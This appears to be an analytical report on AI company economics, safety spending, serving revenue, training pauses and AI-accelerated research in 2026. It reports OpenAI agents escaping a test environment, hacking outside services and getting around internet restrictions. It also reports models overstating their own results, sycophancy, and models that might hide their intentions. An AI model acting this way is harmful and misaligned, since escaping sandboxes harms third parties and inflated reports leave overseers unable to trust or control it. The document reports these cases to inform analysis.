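American courts have not settled how far responsibility extends up the supply chain. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company and Google after her son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims proceed, including one that treated Google as the supplier of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether Google was liable.

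Government lawsuits could affect a product's design more than claims about single conversations do. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. The states based their case on consumer-protection law and used New Mexico's case against Meta as a template.

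Responsibility is weakest for open-weight models. Common open licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, disclaim the developer's liability. The developer can filter requests to its own service, but not requests to copies of the model run elsewhere. An independent host can add its own classifiers, but a user who wants to avoid them can choose a host without them or run the model privately.

Moonshot therefore put a safeguard into the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so K3.1 Pro kept more than four-fifths of the improvement. Removing the material adds no cost per token and affects every copy of the model. But it makes the model somewhat less useful to people who defend computer systems, and someone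 with the weights could try to teach it the missing skills.

### Budgets and staff

No public accounts divide a frontier developer's yearly spending into safety research, safeguards for the running service and everything else. The best recent figure is for Anthropic, which used 6% of its R&D compute for safety in one week of July 2026. The company's computing bill for the first half of the year was $8.9 billion. Serving reportedly cost $2.4 billion of that, which leaves at most $6.5 billion for R&D compute, and 6% of $6.5 billion is $390 million.

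A safeguard that adds 1% to a $2.4 billion serving bill would cost $24 million. At the old 23.7%, it would cost about $570 million, more than the estimate for all the computing power used in safety research. Classifiers that expensive could have seriously competed with safety research for funding, but cheaper ones have removed that problem. Neither sum includes staff, who may cost more than the chips in some kinds of safety work.

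In July 2023, OpenAI made a much larger promise, to give a new "Superalignment" team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received the promised computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

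Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the amount would soon have been a small share of its computing capacity. That capacity grew more than ninefold in 2024 and 2025, so 20% of what the company had at the end of 2023 was about 2% of what it had two years later. The share would be higher if the promise also covered capacity that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

Figures on staff are even scarcer. From April 2026, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers stopped working on pre-training or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work. The move took substantial effort away from product work, but it doesn't show how many people work on safety permanently.

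Anthropic's legal structure lets it spend money on safety but doesn't require it to spend any minimum amount. Anthropic told investors that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance their financial interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the board. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus understates the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, perhaps to make it sound like a normal business.

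Resignations are weaker evidence because they show that some insiders were worried, but not how much their companies spend on safety. The State of AI reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research and the original work on its classifiers, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". A researcher who had worked on pre-training at both OpenAI and Anthropic later left and accused both of acting irresponsibly.

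In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on public evidence and on survey answers from the companies that replied. The table shows the grades for five of the nine companies.

| Company | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D− | F |
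| xAI | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers plans and research for preventing AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Seven of the nine companies scored lower on existential safety than on current harms, and the other two failed both. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. They criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause development.

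The institute campaigns on AI risk, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. The grades are expert opinions about policies and practices, and are weak evidence of how much companies spend. Low marks for existential safety may also reflect how hard the problem is, since nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than its makers.

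### Does deployment teach safety?

OpenAI has long argued that releasing models step by step helps developers learn how to make them safe. The events of 2025 partly support this. OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy that users noticed within days. After its work on users in distress, the company added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies, problems that had appeared in service, to its standard tests for future models. Anthropic also needed real traffic to find out how often its classifiers would refuse harmless requests.

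Developers learn the most from customers' use of a model about failures that are common and visible. A failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations will happen about 10,000 times in a billion, which gives developers plenty of examples to study. But a model might help someone release a dangerous virus only once, and that first example would come too late to prevent the harm. Customers also can't report that a model is hiding its intentions if it hides them well. Developers have to look for these dangers through research and deliberate testing.

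Urgent harms can draw people away from that research because they bring immediate lawsuits, bad publicity and lost customers. Leike's account of OpenAI fits this concern, although he described research competing with products, not with work on product safety. Anthropic's classifiers are a counterexample because they address a rare and extreme danger. Commercial pressure also seems to have improved them, since Cunningham and colleagues write that the first version's high cost and refusal rate had limited its use.

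Nobody outside the companies can tell which effect is larger without budgets for successive years. Anthropic's reorganisation in spring 2026 shows that a large safety effort can leave a gap. The reorganisation concentrated on protecting model weights, customers' data and the company's own systems. Anthropic later said this work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where it generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. All four break-ins it later disclosed had happened in evaluations built by one such partner.

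## Does revenue from serving slow or speed the race to stronger models?

Revenue from serving has probably sped up the race so far, because it pays for larger training runs and gives developers more sales to lose if they fall behind. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training twice in 2026, while its sales were growing quickly, so a developer can afford to stop for a few weeks. But Anthropic has said it would pause only if its competitors did too. Both companies also use more and more inference in their own research, and they can run it on some of the chips they bought to serve customers.

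### Why it might slow the race

A chip serving customers can't train a model at the same time. In Amodei's simplified example of an AI company, demand 40% above plan cuts R&D compute from $50 billion to $30 billion. Customer demand probably also helped limit the size of OpenAI's training run for GPT-5 in early 2025.

Investors may also want to keep the profits from serving instead of spending them on the next model. Anthropic has had public shareholders since November 2026, but they have little power to make it do this. According to Anthropic, a company organised by its founders holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the trust described earlier can elect a majority of the board. Other shareholders can push the share price down by selling, but they can't force a smaller research budget by voting.

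Developers would also earn more from existing models if they replaced them less often. GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model for four months, but it would have needed about ten to recover its development cost. Slower releases would help only if competitors slowed down as well.

Finally, a company with enough steady income to pay its own bills may be able to delay a training run that looks unsafe. A start-up that needs new funding every year has less freedom to wait, because it has to keep showing investors better models.

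### Why it might speed the race

In Amodei's example, each dollar spent on serving supports three dollars of revenue. If a company moves $1 billion of computing capacity from research to serving and finds enough customers for it, research loses that capacity this year, but revenue rises by $3 billion. If the company spends more than a third of the added revenue on R&D compute the next year, research gets back more than it lost.

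This works only if the company can buy more chips. When chips are scarce, some of the extra revenue goes to paying higher prices, as it did when Anthropic bought expensive short-term capacity, or to buying chips that other companies would have bought. Revenue then speeds up the richest developers more than the industry as a whole. Long-term contracts have a similar effect, because a developer that has already paid for capacity can do research with whatever its customers don't use.

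Competition gives developers a reason to spend the money on stronger models. Suppose two developers have equally good models, no serving costs, and half the market each. Either can develop a better model for $5 billion. If only one does, it wins 80% of the market. The table uses invented figures to show what each developer earns after development costs.

| | $20 billion market | $100 billion market |
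|---|---|---|
| Neither develops a better model | $10 billion each | $50 billion each |
| Only one does | $11 billion and $4 billion | $75 billion and $20 billion |
| Both do | $5 billion each | $45 billion each |

In both markets, each developer earns more by developing the better model, whatever the other does. If both develop it, each ends up $5 billion worse off than if neither had. Agreeing to hold back would save each of them that $5 billion in either market, but a developer that broke the agreement would gain $25 billion in the larger market, compared with $1 billion in the smaller one. Growing revenue therefore makes a voluntary slowdown harder to maintain unless each company can check what the other is doing.

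The result depends on how readily customers switch. If a better model won only 55% of the market, neither developer would have a reason to build it in the $20 billion market, and building it would only break even in the $100 billion market. The competition between Claude Code and Codex suggests the true figure may lie in between. Better models can also expand the whole market, which gives developers another reason to build them.

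### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services (Fortune, 2026). On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used in training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

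OpenAI announced the pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). At that point, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued.

The second pause was broader, covering training, evaluation and tool-based use of OpenAI's most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). An agent in a training run had got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates the pause from September 20 to October 1.

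There is no visible sign that OpenAI lost customers because of either pause. All of the first pause and most of the second were in the third quarter, when revenue rose by nearly half. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between the two pauses, on September 3. Weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT Work roughly doubled between August and October.

But a pause in training mainly affects future models, so lost sales might not appear until a later quarter. OpenAI said that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no amount. Any delay was short enough that OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

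The pauses are weak evidence that income makes a company willing to wait. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, so investors were paying for part of the delay. It also had an unusually strong reason to stop, since its models had just broken into other companies' systems. And two weeks is only about a ninth of the time GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model. A six-month pause would be a much harder test, because competitors could release one or two new models during it.

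OpenAI's leaders seem to have had doubts about the pace even without an incident to prompt them. In a post on September 6, three days after Astra's release, the company's chief scientist argued that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

### Anthropic's conditions

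Anthropic set out its position on pausing AI development in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. The paper describes how the company is delegating more of its AI development to AI, and discusses recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic supported a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to stop under the same conditions. Tom's Hardware reported Anthropic's reasoning that a halt by one company would change who leads but have no wider effect.

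Anthropic told investors something similar. Mowshowitz reads its October prospectus as putting recursive self-improvement at the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. He also concludes that the company would let outside evaluators work inside it without waiting for other companies to do the same, but would take the other steps to control the pace of development only if the whole industry did.

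Companies list every serious risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning about rivals doesn't show how likely Anthropic thinks that outcome is. Anthropic's position on pausing also suits its commercial interests. In the example with two developers, each saves $5 billion if both pause, but a company that pauses alone loses customers.

Anthropic amended the filing twice in early November as its view of its progress changed. In the first amendment, it warned that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that to meet the threshold, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause.

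Anthropic wrote in the second amendment, on November 10, that "we have met this threshold based on what we expect from future models". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a day earlier the company had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns Anthropic's overall rate of progress.

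### Inference as a research input

When researchers use agents to write code and run experiments, inference becomes part of the cost of developing a model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, at the prices customers pay, the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Agents worked a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked.

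OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), put the median at $2,400 a day, about four times the August figure. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

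Even this much use probably takes up only a small part of OpenAI's capacity. Suppose the company has 1,000 researchers who each use an average of $12,000 a day, five times the median, for 250 days a year (these figures are all invented except the median). That comes to $3 billion at list prices. If the computing costs a quarter of the list price, OpenAI spends $750 million on it, or 1.5% of the $50 billion it committed to computing power for 2026. But when customers want more than OpenAI can serve, the cost is closer to the $3 billion it could have earned by selling those tokens.

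The share may be higher at Anthropic, where AI-driven research and development used about 12% of R&D compute in one week of July. Tom's Hardware reported that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. On an internal test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold improvement in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold improvement in April 2026.

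More code and faster training software don't necessarily improve models at the same rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), summarised in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), looked at the models themselves. Over 11 weeks, a small METR team examined internal performance data, training compute, staffing figures and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

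METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, an obvious alternative explanation, didn't account for the acceleration it found. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had suggested compute growth as the reason for an earlier jump in Anthropic's results, since Mythos cost about five times as much as earlier models and was therefore perhaps five times as large.

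The size of the acceleration is much less certain. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the argument in full. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are counted alongside public ones.

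Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) found a limit to what agents can do by themselves. It tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' reports overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method.

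These results are compatible, because agents can save researchers a lot of time on coding, monitoring and repairs while people still come up with most of the important ideas. OpenAI's September figures are consistent with this, since people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

### How much do more chips help research?

Cotra uses a simple model to work out how productive Anthropic's researchers must have become if METR is right. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If each normally contributes half of all progress, and training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better methods takes researchers' work (labour) and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

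research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same chips, tripling output takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates a four- to ninefold increase, perhaps tenfold by now because good ideas get harder to find.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much research output a developer would gain by moving chips from serving to research. Suppose it has 50 units of computing power for serving and 50 for research, all used for experiments. Moving 10 units from serving to research raises experiment compute by 20% and research output by about 10%. The developer also gives up a fifth of its serving revenue, or $30 billion a year in Amodei's example. A developer with plenty of customers would rarely find that worthwhile, but one with idle servers could get the same benefit while losing almost no revenue.

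### How quickly can developers switch chips?

OpenAI has published the best evidence on switching chips between uses, although it covers moves between research projects rather than away from customers. On August 7, the company restricted work on Astra because the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the reinforcement learning workloads OpenAI analysed, the number of GPUs working on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week. The number working on other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in these workloads, and that total use fell by about 2%.

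OpenAI concluded that computing power "remains valuable and flexible" under new restrictions, and that researchers will find other uses for it. A pause on one model may therefore do little to slow a company's other research.

Developers can switch some capacity between serving and training within a day, as Anthropic reportedly did in early 2026. Suppose a developer has 100 units of serving capacity and customers need only 40 of them for eight hours each night. The developer can use the other 60 for research during those hours without turning any customers away, which adds an average of 20 units of research capacity over the full day.

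Reinforcement learning is well suited to this spare capacity, because copies of a model can generate attempts separately. Small experiments are also fairly easy to move onto it. A large pre-training run needs many closely connected chips for weeks, so a developer can't easily run one on servers at different sites that are free only at night.

Contracts also limit switching. A developer can't redirect chips that a cloud company uses to serve its own customers, and a business expects to receive the volume it paid for. Security is a newer obstacle. OpenAI now requires its strictest safeguards for work on Astra, and in August many workloads were waiting to move to environments that met the new standard. Monitoring research inference also increases the compute it needs by roughly 20%.

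These limits would slow a return to frontier development but not prevent it. If half of OpenAI's fleet was for inference at the end of 2025, that half had the computing power of about 870,000 H100s. The cluster that trained GPT-6 Astra had the computing power of about 250,000 H100s. A developer that had stopped training but kept an inference fleet as large as OpenAI's could match that cluster with less than a third of its fleet, provided enough of the chips were in one place.

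Whether developers retreat from the frontier therefore depends more on their choices than on their hardware. They could reverse a retreat within months, especially if they had kept their researchers and continued to run experiments. Reversing it would be harder if they had replaced general-purpose chips with ones designed only for inference. The ability to switch chips from serving customers to training is also a problem for any agreement to limit training, because inspectors would have to watch even the chips that companies say they use for customers.

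### Faster models, slower effects

Even if developers race to build stronger models, the rest of the economy may change more slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. A hospital or bank may need years to change its procedures, train staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes, even if the model it needs already exists.

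Slow adoption could let existing models earn money for longer, which supports the case that revenue from serving slows the race. But customers who already use agents can try a better one without reorganising again, so a developer that delays a stronger model still risks losing its most valuable customers.

AI companies are also among the quickest adopters. Their researchers know the tools well and can often test an agent's code within minutes. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The models' failure to match a human training method in Epoch AI's test fits that view, since inventing a method is far more open-ended than making existing code run faster.
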